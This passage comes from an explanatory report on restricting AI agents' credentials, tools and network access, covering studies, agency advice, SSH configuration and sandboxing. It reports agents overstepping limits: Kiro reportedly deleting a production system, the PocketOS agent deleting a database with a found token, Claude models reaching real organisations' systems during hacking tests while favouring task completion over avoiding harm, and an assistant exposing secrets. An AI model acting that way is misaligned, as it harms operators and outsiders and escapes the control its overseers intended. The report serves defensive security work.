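Step 1 fails for some jobs because nobody can list the operations in advance. Suppose restarting the booking service no longer fixes its hangs, and someone has to find the cause. They may need to inspect its memory, look at its network connections or compare its files with last month's, choosing each check based on what they found in the last. A few read-only operations would cover part of this work, but the fault may well be somewhere nobody anticipated. A lot of older software also has no API, and some programs accept only typed commands.

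Barrett and colleagues make the same allowance for people. They write that a bad change can break a system in endless ways and that there are endless ways to fix it, so the necessary steps may not exist in any API. They suggest letting an administrator work through a closely monitored machine that connects only to the systems concerned, possibly with a colleague approving each command. For emergencies, they also keep a "breakglass" mechanism that bypasses the normal permission checks, and the team later reviews each use. If people repeatedly use it for the same task, the API probably lacks an operation it should have. An operator can likewise review an agent's shell sessions and turn recurring commands into named operations.

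Narrow access also takes work, because someone has to write and maintain the operations and explain refusals to annoyed colleagues. Barrett and colleagues warn that people who lack a proper place to run tests will run them in production. Similarly, if a company makes scoped access too painful, its developers may paste their own passwords into an agent's settings.

### Whether restricted tools make agents less useful

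The strongest evidence for giving agents a command line comes from Bechard and colleagues. They gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext, which handles things like invoices and stock. Agents with a fixed set of tools completed 33–39% of the tasks, depending on the model. Agents that had only a terminal and a file system, and called the platforms' APIs from the terminal, completed 73–79%.

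Much of the gap came from missing tools. The ServiceNow set had 83 tools, but it lacked tools for tasks such as ordering from the company catalogue or reading a dashboard chart, which made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible. On the 444 tasks that every type of agent could in principle do, agents with fixed tools completed 52–60%, compared with 73–79% for those with a terminal. The fixed tools still limited what agents could do on these tasks. For example, a tool for creating an incident report might accept only a few fields when the API behind it accepts dozens.

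Bechard and colleagues then tested two of the models without a terminal, giving them a single tool that could send any request to the platform's API. This closed nearly the whole gap. They conclude that most of the advantage comes from flexible use of the API rather than from the terminal. In the ServiceNow runs they analysed, 97.3% of the agent's tool calls were API requests sent from the command line.

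These agents ran their commands in their own sandbox and did not log in to the servers behind ServiceNow or the other platforms. On those platforms, they could do only what the API and their account allowed. The study therefore supports giving an agent a shell on its own isolated machine and a suitable API credential, which gives it much less access than a remote shell on a production server. Bechard and colleagues likewise regard the credential as the place to apply control. A list of permitted commands gives little protection if one of those commands can send any request to the API, whereas an account with a limited role restricts what every command can do through the API.

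The study also overstates what a careful operator would lose. Bechard and colleagues used publicly available tool sets without adapting them to the tasks, whereas an operator who follows step 1 starts from the operations the job needs. The study included no attacks. The researchers checked only whether the requested change had happened, though a separate audit of the agents' requests found few unintended changes.

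Restricting an agent's tools seems to hinder it much less when the remaining tools can do the same work. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, July 2026) compared three sets of tools on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The first set was the agent's usual one, with a shell and separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The second had a shell and read-only tools for browsing files. The third had a single tool that ran Python or shell code. Each agent attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 repairs to existing software, three times with each set.

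The table compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two sets.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in share of tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computing | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% |
| Software repairs | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% |
| Software repairs | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically significant, and among the differences in cost, only the two large savings are significant. Codex saved money on repairs partly because it could bundle several steps into one script, and it made about 17 tool calls per task instead of 23. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, which used more text, but its extra cost came mostly from failed attempts. On the repairs it could solve with every set of tools, the extra cost shrank to 4.1%.

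Yang, Yu and Desell changed the agents' choice of tools but left their authority largely as it was, so their results don't prove that restricting an agent has no drawbacks. Every agent could still run code, which let an agent with one tool do almost everything that an agent with many could. The restrictions on Codex were also only instructions in its prompt, though it mostly obeyed them. In the audited repair runs, it used the editing tool 4 times when the one-tool rule forbade it, compared with 344 times when the tool was allowed.

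Both studies suggest that agents fail when they lack an operation they need, but lose little when they lack a tool they can do without. Neither study tested an agent with a short list of operations written for its particular job, which is the case that matters most here. There is no obvious reason for the agent's success rate to fall much if the list is complete. If operations are missing, the agent will fail on some tasks, but the operator will at least find out which ones to add.

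### The agencies' advice

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised against giving AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, one of the partners, published a web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July.

The agencies warn about broad access with an invented scenario. A company wants an agent to handle purchasing without delays, so it gives the agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only when the agent starts work. Later, an intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it can alter contracts and approve payments. PocketOS's token was also convenient to create, and nobody reviewed it afterwards.

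They recommend using restricted APIs or a sandbox to limit the agent to a small range of actions at first, then widening that range as the agent proves reliable. If the agent fails, the operator should narrow its access again. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive job needs an agent. For the 20 servers, an ordinary script could check each one every minute and restart the service when it stops responding. The agent would be useful mainly for reading the logs and working out why the service keeps hanging.

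The guidance rests on scenarios and general security principles, and does not estimate how much useful work a company gives up by following it. The results of Bechard and colleagues suggest that the loss can be large when the restrictions are clumsy. But the guidance and the study conflict less than they appear to, because the agencies object to broad access, while most of the extra success in the study came from flexible API calls, which a company can restrict by limiting the agent's account. The agencies also accept a sandbox as a way to limit an agent, so a shell on an isolated machine need not count as broad access.

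The agencies' advice does rule out an administrator login on production servers, and they are probably right, because an agent can get most of what such a login offers in safer ways. If restarts stop working on the 20 servers, the company can give the agent a shell on a copy of one server, with customer data and credentials removed, and let it look for the fault there. A person can then apply any fix it finds to the real servers, two at a time.

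## Limiting what a credential allows

The booking company has decided to let its agent read logs and restart one service on 20 servers, and now needs credentials that allow little else. A credential can limit whose identity the agent uses, which operations it can perform, on which targets, for how long, and from where.

An SSH key has few of these limits by default. As OpenBSD documents, an administrator can add most of them on each server, in the line of text that registers the agent's public key. For a key that may only run a restart script, the line could be:

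```
restrict,command="/usr/local/sbin/restart-booking",from="192.0.2.10",expiry-time="20270105" ssh-ed25519 AAAA...
```

The text from `ssh-ed25519` onwards is the public key, cut short here. Everything before it is optional.

### Whose identity

The server keeps that line in a file belonging to one account, and only the agent should use that account. If the agent logs in as an employee, it gets every permission the employee has collected, including those for jobs that ended years ago. Okta, which sells identity software, warns in *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* that working under human credentials can also "obscure accountability", since investigators may be unable to tell the agent's actions from the employee's.

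SSH certificates help limit what a credential allows. A certificate contains a public key and conditions on its use, signed by an issuing authority. The issuer can also include a label, such as the agent's name and a task number, which the server logs at each login.

Giving an agent a separate account restricts little by itself. The agent can still read any file on the machine that is open to all accounts, and if three agents share the account, each has the permissions that the other two need. Similarly, an agent can use an API with its own service identity instead of an employee's token, but someone still has to choose what that identity may do.

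Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had an outage in December 2025 that reportedly began with an agent using an engineer's permissions. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes without oversight, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Kiro reportedly had operator-level permissions, and no rule required a colleague to review its changes. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a weaker source that retells the same story, says explicitly that Kiro inherited the permissions of the engineer overseeing it, which exceeded the intended limits and let it skip the usual approval by several people.

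Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption was brief, affected one service (a tool that shows customers their AWS costs) in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer enquiries. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A senior Amazon employee told the newspaper, according to The Stack, that there had been two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

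The two sides agree that the role had too many permissions. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. An engineer using the role could indeed have deleted the system, but would probably have hesitated to delete something customers were using in order to fix a fault in it. Amazon's reply doesn't describe what Kiro did, so it neither confirms nor denies the reported deletion. The dispute over blame matters little for setting permissions, because Kiro could not have made the reported deletion, whatever its reasoning, if it had worked under its own identity without the right to delete production systems.

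Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents.

### Which operations

The `command` option in the example line ties the key to one program. The server runs the restart script whatever the agent requests, including a shell, another command or a file transfer. OpenBSD suggests using such a key to allow remote backups and nothing else.

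Even with a fixed command, the agent could still ask the server to relay network traffic to other machines. The `restrict` option disables this and several other features, and will also include any restrictions that later versions of OpenSSH add.

The agent can now use the key only for what the script allows. The server passes the agent's original request to the script as text, so one script can offer two or three operations by checking the text against a short list and refusing anything else. A script that ran the text as a command would give the agent a shell again. The script also runs with all the account's permissions, so a bug in it could expose everything the account can reach.

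An administrator also has to protect the line that restricts the key, because the file of permitted keys is by default in the account's home directory, where the account can usually edit it. According to OpenBSD's *sshd_config*, the manual for the server's settings, the administrator can keep the file somewhere else or set the fixed command in the server's own configuration, which overrides the key's option. The same settings can limit an account to file transfer within one directory, which would suit an agent that only reads logs. The agent could still read every log in that directory, including any customer details.

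Restarting a service usually requires administrator rights, but the agent's account doesn't need all of them. A sudo rule can let the account run one exact command, including its arguments, as the administrator. But when a booking service restarts, it reloads its program and configuration files. If the agent's account can edit those files, it can use the restart to run new code with the service's rights. The administrator therefore has to check who can write to every file the permitted command uses.

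API scopes commonly combine a resource with a verb, such as reading issues or writing them. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) lists 15 permissions of this kind for agents in an imaginary software company. For example, `jira_read` lets an agent read the company's issue tracker, and `jira_write` lets it make changes. Noyan separates the two because reading mainly risks leaks, while writing can cause lasting changes or let the agent impersonate someone. Each permission matches a credential or guardrail that a company could put in place. The list has no permission for writing to databases because the company's policy never lets agents do that.

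A scope that allows refunds allows a refund of $5 or $5,000 unless the payment service also checks the amount. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) describes a support agent that reads tickets, issues partial refunds and posts an update for colleagues, all in one task. A cap of $50 per refund would still let such an agent pay out $50,000 in 1,000 refunds, so the service also needs a daily cap, perhaps $1,000. That cap should apply to each agent rather than each token. If each token had its own $1,000 allowance and the agent received a new token every 15 minutes, it could pay out $96,000 a day.

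### Which targets

An SSH key works only on machines that list it, so the booking company can register the agent's key on its 20 servers and nowhere else. Certificates need more care because a server accepts them from any issuing authority it trusts, and a company may well have hundreds of servers that trust the same one. To limit a certificate, the issuer writes names into it, and each server can keep a list of the names it accepts for each account. The company could issue certificates with the name `booking-restart` and add that name to the lists on only those 20 servers.

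The defaults are much wider. According to an older edition of the manual for *ssh-keygen*, OpenBSD's program for issuing certificates, a certificate is valid for all users by default and allows traffic forwarding. The OpenSSH 10.3 release notes describe a related problem in earlier versions, in which a certificate containing no names matched every name on the server's list under one server configuration. Issuers should therefore always fill in the names, even when testing.

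SSH forwarding can also let an agent with access to one machine reach others through it. If the agent needs forwarding to reach a single internal service, an administrator can permit it to that host and port alone. However, OpenBSD cautions that disabling forwarding "does not improve security unless users are also denied shell access", because anyone with a shell can install their own forwarding software. Limiting forwarding is therefore useful when a key is tied to one command. It gives almost no protection against an agent with a general shell, whose connections have to be restricted at the network level.

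Some API tokens, like Railway's project tokens, work only in one project or one environment. Jones and Hardt's standard for bearer tokens recommends that each token identify the service it is for, so that other services can refuse it. A token with these limits still gives access to everything inside its project. If the project contains both the web server and the customer database, the company may need to move them into separate projects before a project token can limit access to just one of them.

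In Noyan's list, the `http_request` permission doesn't specify a target, so it covers every address an agent can reach, from the company's internal systems to a stranger's website. A rule against combining it with database access would prevent some leaks, but would also stop an agent from reading a database and notifying an internal service, which Noyan describes as a common workflow. A permission that listed the allowed addresses could allow this workflow while blocking requests to outside websites.

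### For how long

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment while it is valid, it will keep working for half its lifetime on average. That is about six months for a key valid for a year, and seven and a half minutes for a certificate valid for 15 minutes.

SSH certificates are valid by default until what OpenBSD calls "the distant future", so someone has to choose a shorter lifetime. For APIs, Jones and Hardt recommend that bearer tokens last an hour or less.

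Because each certificate lasts 15 minutes, an agent that worked around the clock would need 35,040 of them a year, so the company needs a system that issues them automatically. A thief who copies one certificate and leaves has only minutes to use it. But an intruder who stays on the agent's machine may be able to request new ones in the agent's name, and the short lifetime would then do little to stop them.

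In OAuth, a program can get new access tokens by exchanging a refresh token, which usually lasts longer than an access token. Under Hardt's standard, the new token's scope can be narrower than the original grant but never wider. Software outside the agent's reach could therefore hold a refresh token that carries a user's general permission to work with a project, and give the agent a short-lived access token that only reads issues while it writes a summary. The refresh token needs more protection than the access tokens.

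A certificate's short life doesn't limit what the agent can do before the certificate expires. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, well within a 15-minute certificate. The rate limit in the 20-server example allows no more than two restarts in any ten minutes, so the agent can make at most four during the life of one certificate. Neither the expiry nor the rate limit helps with operations like deleting a database, where one call is enough to do the damage.

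An SSH session can also outlast the certificate that opened it. The server checks the certificate's dates at login, so an agent that logs in with a 15-minute certificate can stay logged in all day. OpenSSH doesn't close idle sessions by default, and if an administrator sets an idle timeout, a busy agent won't trigger it. OpenBSD also warns that closing an idle session does not guarantee that the programs it started will stop. Ending access after 15 minutes therefore requires a separate mechanism to close the session and stop those programs.

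### From where

The `from` option in the example line accepts the key only from the address 192.0.2.10, where the agent's harness runs. Without this option, OpenBSD notes, a thief could use a stolen key "from anywhere in the world". Certificates can have the same restriction, and the server's settings can limit an account to logins from particular hosts, whichever key is used.

Restricting a shell credential to certain network addresses works best when the agent's machine has its own fixed address. If the whole office shares one public address, a thief on the office network can still use a stolen credential. If the agent runs in a cloud service whose addresses change, the administrator may have to allow a large range that other customers may also use. Some API services offer a similar list of permitted addresses for each token. Without such a list, a bearer token works from any machine that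 can reach the service.

Restricting a credential to certain network addresses and a short lifetime mainly protects against theft. An agent that restarts a healthy server after misreading a log, or follows instructions planted in a web page, still has a valid certificate and connects from the right address. Only the limits on identity, operations and targets reduce what such an agent can do, so a company with little time should start with those.

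### Noyan's experiment with permissions for each task

A company that limits a credential's operations and targets must also decide how often to set those limits. Most companies set permissions by role. A finance employee gets every permission that finance employees ever need, because nobody has time to change each person's permissions for each task. Noyan argues that agents remove this obstacle, since their tasks arrive as text that software can read. A program could work out which permissions a task needs in well under a second and issue only those.

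Noyan (2026) tested this idea in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 invented tasks for a fictional company with six departments, including engineering, finance and legal. One run of a language model wrote the tasks without seeing the list of 15 permissions, and a separate run labelled each task with the permissions it needed. Noyan also labelled 60 of the tasks by hand. The two sets of labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Noyan reviewed the 20 disagreements and found 10 human errors, 8 model errors and 2 unclear cases. This check is useful but not independent, because the same person did the hand labelling and the review.

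Role limits were hard to write even for a small imaginary company. In the first complete set of tasks, Noyan found 46 cases where a task needed a permission its department lacked, although each of these tasks described plausible work. Engineers, for example, weren't permitted to read email. After Noyan widened some limits and clarified the company's policy, 3 cases remained.

The system under test has three layers, and an agent gets a permission only if all three allow it:

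- *Role limits* set the most that an agent in each department can have.
- *A classifier*, a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks, reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs. It has to be more confident before granting a riskier permission.
- *Forbidden combinations* remove a permission that is dangerous alongside another, such as making web requests while holding access to a database.

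Noyan sorted the 15 permissions into three risk tiers. The four in the riskiest tier count for 3 points each, eight count for 2 and three count for 1. An agent with all 15 therefore has 31 points of exposure. Noyan then measured how much of this exposure each arrangement removed, on average, over the 100 tasks that the classifier had not seen in training.

| Limits applied | Points removed, out of 31 | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
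|---|---|---|---|
| Role limits only | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

Most of the improvement came from the classifier. An agent with role limits alone still had 22.35 points of exposure per task, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.85. But about a fifth of the tasks lost a permission they needed, so the agent would fail or have to ask for more access.

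Before the experiment, Noyan decided that such a system should be deployed only if it withheld a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and its precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged at least 90% across the 15 permissions. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan tried as the classifier, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. At the same thresholds, the trained classifier withheld a needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%.

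The exposure figure can't show this problem, because its formula looks only at what the agent still has:

exposure removed = 1 − (average points still granted ÷ 31).

Removing a permission that the task needs raises the score as much as removing an unnecessary one. A system that removed every permission would score 100% but complete no tasks. In the table, adding role limits to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, entirely because two tasks lost a permission they needed.

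With the classifier alone, agents had an average of 4.89 points, of which only 0.53 were unnecessary. The tasks therefore needed at least 4.36 points on average, so a perfect classifier would have scored at most about 86%, and 100% is the wrong target. By this measure, the trained classifier was already close to the maximum and mainly needed to get better at choosing which permissions to withhold.

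Forbidding certain combinations of permissions added nothing because the classifier never granted one. Noyan also tested the bans without the classifier, as if an attacker had got past it. They reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions, but the bans applied because the department's role included both. Noyan suggests checking combinations when the agent uses them, but has not tested this.

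### Command execution in Noyan's list

One of the 15 permissions, `code_execute`, covers running code. It is a single yes-or-no label that does not distinguish a sandbox from a production server, an ordinary account from root, or one fixed script from a full shell. Whatever its tier, it counts for at most 3 of the 31 points, or about 10%.

That probably understates its importance. The score adds up permissions as if they were independent, but an agent that can run code may not need some of the other permissions. Depending on the machine, it could use code to read files, make web requests or reach a database whose password is in a configuration file. Removing `http_request` from such an agent accomplishes little if the machine still has an open internet connection. The experiment supports issuing narrower API credentials for each task, but offers little guidance on how to narrow a shell.

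All 600 tasks were also legitimate, so the experiment did not test the classifier against an attacker. The classifier reads the user's request and not the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot argue for more access. But someone who can influence the request may get unnecessary permissions granted, within the role limits and forbidden combinations. Christodorescu and colleagues object that if a model used as a security check correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, attackers can search for the other 1%. For this reason, Noyan keeps fixed role limits on what the classifier can grant, even though they barely changed the results.

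### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

Least privilege depends on someone knowing what the task needs. Often nobody does, including the person who assigns it. Noyan gives the example of an agent investigating a fault in production. Based on the request, the agent seems to need only the issue tracker. After reading the issue, it finds that it must look at the source code, and then that it must run the code to reproduce the bug. A classifier given only the request cannot predict this. The company can grant the small set of permissions and let the agent get stuck, or grant everything the investigation might need, which is nearly as broad as limiting access by role.

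Resetting an agent's permissions whenever its task changes is risky because by then the agent has read material that may contain planted instructions. If the program that sets permissions also reads this material, those instructions can influence its decision. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the agent's memory and setting new permissions for the new task. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned, which in a fault investigation may be most of the work done so far.

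In the research systems CaMeL and FIDES, the agent first writes a program for the whole task, which ordinary software can analyse before it runs. This analysis depends on tools with clearly defined effects. Software can readily check a step that reads issue 745, but a shell command may start a script that does almost anything. The agent would also have to submit a new plan at every stage of an investigation.

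Some companies accept the risk of broad access because it makes agents more useful. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that it now routinely gives its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused a year earlier, and that its developers are more productive as a result. It says that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing. This is one company's judgement about its own model and services, and Anthropic has more ways to monitor Claude than most of its customers do. Accepting this risk is reasonable where an outage would be a nuisance, but much less so where customers would lose their data.

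Task-based limits still help with open-ended work, because it is easier to list what a job will never need than everything it will need. Noyan points out that an agent debugging a fault probably doesn't need to send chat messages. The booking company can't predict which logs and settings will explain why its service hangs, but it knows that the investigation won't involve issuing refunds, reading the payroll or deleting backups. It can withhold those permissions from the start and let the agent read widely elsewhere, while requiring a separate decision before the agent changes anything.

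A company can also learn which permissions its agents need before it enforces stricter limits. Noyan's system has a mode in which agents keep the full permissions of their role while software records each action the stricter limits would have blocked. After a few weeks, the records would show which limits are too tight for ordinary work. They might also show an agent using permissions with no apparent connection to its task. Agents could still misuse their permissions during those weeks, so the company should first remove the few that could allow irreversible damage.

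## Keeping the agent, its credentials and production systems apart

Restricting one credential does not restrict the others an agent can find. The booking company can limit its agent's SSH key to running a restart script, but if the agent runs on an administrator's laptop, it can probably read the administrator's keys as well. The PocketOS agent deleted a database using a token that nobody had given it. Host separation reduces this risk by keeping the agent, stored credentials and production systems on different machines or in isolated environments.

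Coding agents often start with no separation. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that they run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user.

### From a separate account to a separate machine

The easiest step is to give the agent its own user account on the machine. The operating system then stops it from reading other accounts' private files, such as the SSH keys in someone's home directory. The agent can still read shared files and use the machine's network connection, and unrestricted sudo access would undo most of the separation.

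A container gives programs their own set of files and their own list of running processes. A program inside it can't open a file on the host, the machine that runs the container, unless whoever started the container shared that file. A developer who shares a whole home directory so that the agent can find one project also shares the keys in that directory. Most containers can also connect to the internet unless someone turns this off.

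Containers on one machine share its kernel, which keeps them separate from each other. NVIDIA considers this a serious weakness for agents, because they run code they have just written, and a flaw in the kernel could let that code take control of the whole machine. Some products put a second, simpler kernel between the container and the real one to handle most requests. NVIDIA prefers this to sharing the kernel directly, but says it may be weaker than a virtual machine.

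A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel controls only the simulated computer, unless the software running the simulation also has a flaw. A virtual machine does not protect passwords copied into it or folders it shares with the host. Virtual machines need extra memory and take time to start, though NVIDIA notes that this overhead is often modest compared with that of calling the model.

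A separate physical computer shares no kernel or memory with other systems, and its owner can wipe it without affecting anything else. A rented cloud host is usually a virtual machine on hardware shared with other customers, so its isolation depends on the cloud company. Many cloud hosts also have an identity that any program on the host can use to call the cloud company's API. If that identity can delete other hosts, putting the agent on a separate host does little to protect them.

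Buck Shlegeris's agent broke a computer other than the one it was running on. The two machines had separate kernels, disks and memory, but the agent could still damage the second because it could log in to it from the first as an administrator.

### What the isolation covers

A strong sandbox gives little protection if parts of the agent run outside it. According to NVIDIA, many products sandbox only the agent's shell commands, so extensions, start-up scripts and programs that supply tools often run with the user's full permissions. NVIDIA recommends running the whole development program, and everything it starts, inside the sandbox. It also recommends that the sandbox block changes to the agent's configuration files, even those in the project folder, because these files can specify programs to start.

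The checks themselves also have to be out of the agent's reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a computer with an untrusted user. The model is the user, and the harness acts as the kernel, deciding which requests to carry out. The paper examines four open-source agents that people run on their own computers: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. Operating systems avoid this by keeping such checks in the kernel, where ordinary programs can't change them.

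The result is surprising because two of the four products emphasise security. IronClaw's developers made it a main design goal, and NemoClaw wraps an existing agent in a restricted environment. Pirch and colleagues picked the most popular product of each type, so other products may do better. They left out coding agents because they consider those more tightly controlled. They conclude that established operating system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses. A buyer still can't judge a product's isolation from its description and has to find out which program enforces each limit and which account that program runs under.

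Sandboxes also become riskier over time as they collect downloaded software, saved credentials and files from earlier projects. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding sandboxes on a schedule, such as weekly.

### Limits on outgoing connections

Isolating an agent's files and processes does not restrict its network access. Many company firewalls mainly filter incoming connections, but an agent opens its connections from inside the network. NVIDIA lists three mandatory controls for coding agents: limiting outgoing connections, blocking writes outside the project folder, and blocking changes to configuration files. Limiting outgoing connections makes it harder for an agent to send secrets to outsiders and for an intruder to control the agent's machine remotely.

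The usual method is to block every destination except those on a short list. A proxy, a program that relays requests, runs outside the sandbox and checks each destination against the list. NVIDIA also recommends that the sandbox use only trusted servers to look up network addresses. The booking company's list might contain the service that runs the model and an internal service that returns logs and performs restarts. The agent could then not connect directly to the 20 servers.

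A list of allowed destinations cannot prevent harm through the destinations on it. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in settings files that Claude Code had saved on developers' machines and that had ended up in public code repositories. Apiiro found another 1,160 secrets in places such as older versions of projects and saved chats with agents. Almost any list would include the service that hosts the developers' code, because they need to reach it, so the files would still have got out.

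### Test environments and real systems

Companies keep test systems separate from production so that mistakes in testing do little damage. The separation works only if the test system has its own credentials and no network route to production. The PocketOS agent was working in the staging environment, but the token it found also worked on production.

Even a well-separated test system has some connection to production, because changes are usually tested so that they can be released. If a pipeline releases an agent's changes automatically, a fault may reach customers minutes later. Test systems can also use live services. A test system with a copy of the customer list and a working email account can send thousands of real emails.

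A test environment can endanger outsiders too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, got into the real systems of three organisations. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a machine belonging to a made-up company. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

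Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found six that had affected real organisations, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six reached systems at the same organisation, including a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed.

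The missing limit was a block on outgoing connections, which the prompt described but the network did not enforce. Anthropic says it would have helped to check every route to the internet before the tests began and to watch the logs in real time.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It also revises Anthropic's July explanation, which was that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After closer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

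The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. This 21% rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500, because Anthropic's total covers every run that might have had an internet connection. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

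All these models were told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent that restarts servers would do harm. They are better evidence that two expert companies can both believe an environment is isolated when it isn't. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary from the security company Sophos, McKerchar advises assuming that an agent can reach the whole internet until its containment has been shown to work. The booking company can test this by trying to connect to an outside website and to the production database from inside the agent's environment. Both attempts should fail, and the company should repeat them after every network change.

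### Secrets in the agent's environment

Goel's experiment showed how easily an agent can read secrets in the environment variables it inherits. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a news story from November 2026, describes a similar case in ordinary work. A coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables instead. This exposed secrets including live production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. A code review doesn't need these credentials, but the assistant was not run in a clean environment that excluded them.

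The story deserves some caution. TechRadar published it with tags naming NordLayer, a network security company, and its product AI Scout, so the account may come from a company that sells protection against such leaks. The headline also relies on the assistant's confession, which is weak evidence, as it was in the PocketOS case. The story is plausible because it matches Goel's result, but it doesn't show how common such leaks are.

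NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the current task requires. Limiting outgoing connections does not replace this precaution, because an agent can misuse a secret at any destination it is allowed to reach.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate service that holds a credential and uses it to make permitted requests for an agent. In the booking company's case, the agent would ask the broker to restart server 7. The broker would check that this agent may restart that server, log in with its own key, run the restart script and return the result. The agent never has the key, so it can't write the key into a log or give it to a stranger.

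NVIDIA also uses the term for a service that issues short-lived tokens on demand. Such a service is easier to add to existing software, but the token may pass through the agent's environment, where it can leak before it expires.

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that separates agents from credentials. When a user sends a message, Agyn starts a group of containers for that conversation. The agent runs in one container, and each tool server, a program that offers the agent certain operations, runs in another. The containers have separate files and processes and share only an internal network connection. Agyn puts each secret only in the container that needs it, usually a tool server's and never the agent's, so the tool server acts as the broker.

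Agyn also gives each agent a certificate that identifies it on the network. The two ends of a connection check each other's certificates before any request goes through, and the agent can reach only the services that a policy allows. Agyn passes the agent's identity along with the request, so every service involved can identify the agent. A broker needs this information because, if it served several agents without distinguishing between them, it could use one agent's permissions for another, much as Hardy's compiler used the operators' permission for a user.

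After five minutes without activity, Agyn normally stops the containers and deletes the agent's network identity. But it keeps the agent's files for the next message, so a password that a tool had written to one of them would remain.

Benkovich and Valkov, who work for Agyn, overstate their design's security when they say it ensures that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. Their evaluation is a table comparing the features of five platforms, with no test of what happens under attack. Containers on the same machine may share a kernel, and Agyn leaves stronger isolation to whoever configures the machines. A tool server could also send the model a password in an error message. But the basic arrangement is sensible, and a company could build a simple version without Agyn.

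A broker does not stop harmful requests that its rules permit. Suppose PocketOS had put its account-wide token in a broker that forwarded any API call. The agent could have deleted the database just as quickly without ever seeing the token. The broker therefore needs its own list of allowed operations and targets, with limits on how often the agent can use them. Similarly, a program that holds an SSH key and approves every login the agent requests protects the key from theft, but lets the agent into every server that accepts the key.

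Keeping all the keys in one place also makes the broker's machine a valuable target. It should run as little other software as possible, and the agent should be able to send it requests but never log in to it.

### Twenty servers as a graph

A broker with a fixed list of operations can't help with a fault that nobody anticipated. If the booking company decides, despite the risk, to let its agent investigate such a fault through a shell on the production servers, it can still limit how many of those servers the agent's machine can reach.

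To work this out, draw each machine as a point, and draw an arrow from machine *A* to machine *B* if something on *A* is enough to log in to *B*. The reach of *A* is then

*R*(*A*) = all machines that can be reached from *A* by following one or more arrows.

If the agent's machine stores one SSH key that 20 servers accept, a bad command in a loop or an intruder on that machine can affect all 20.

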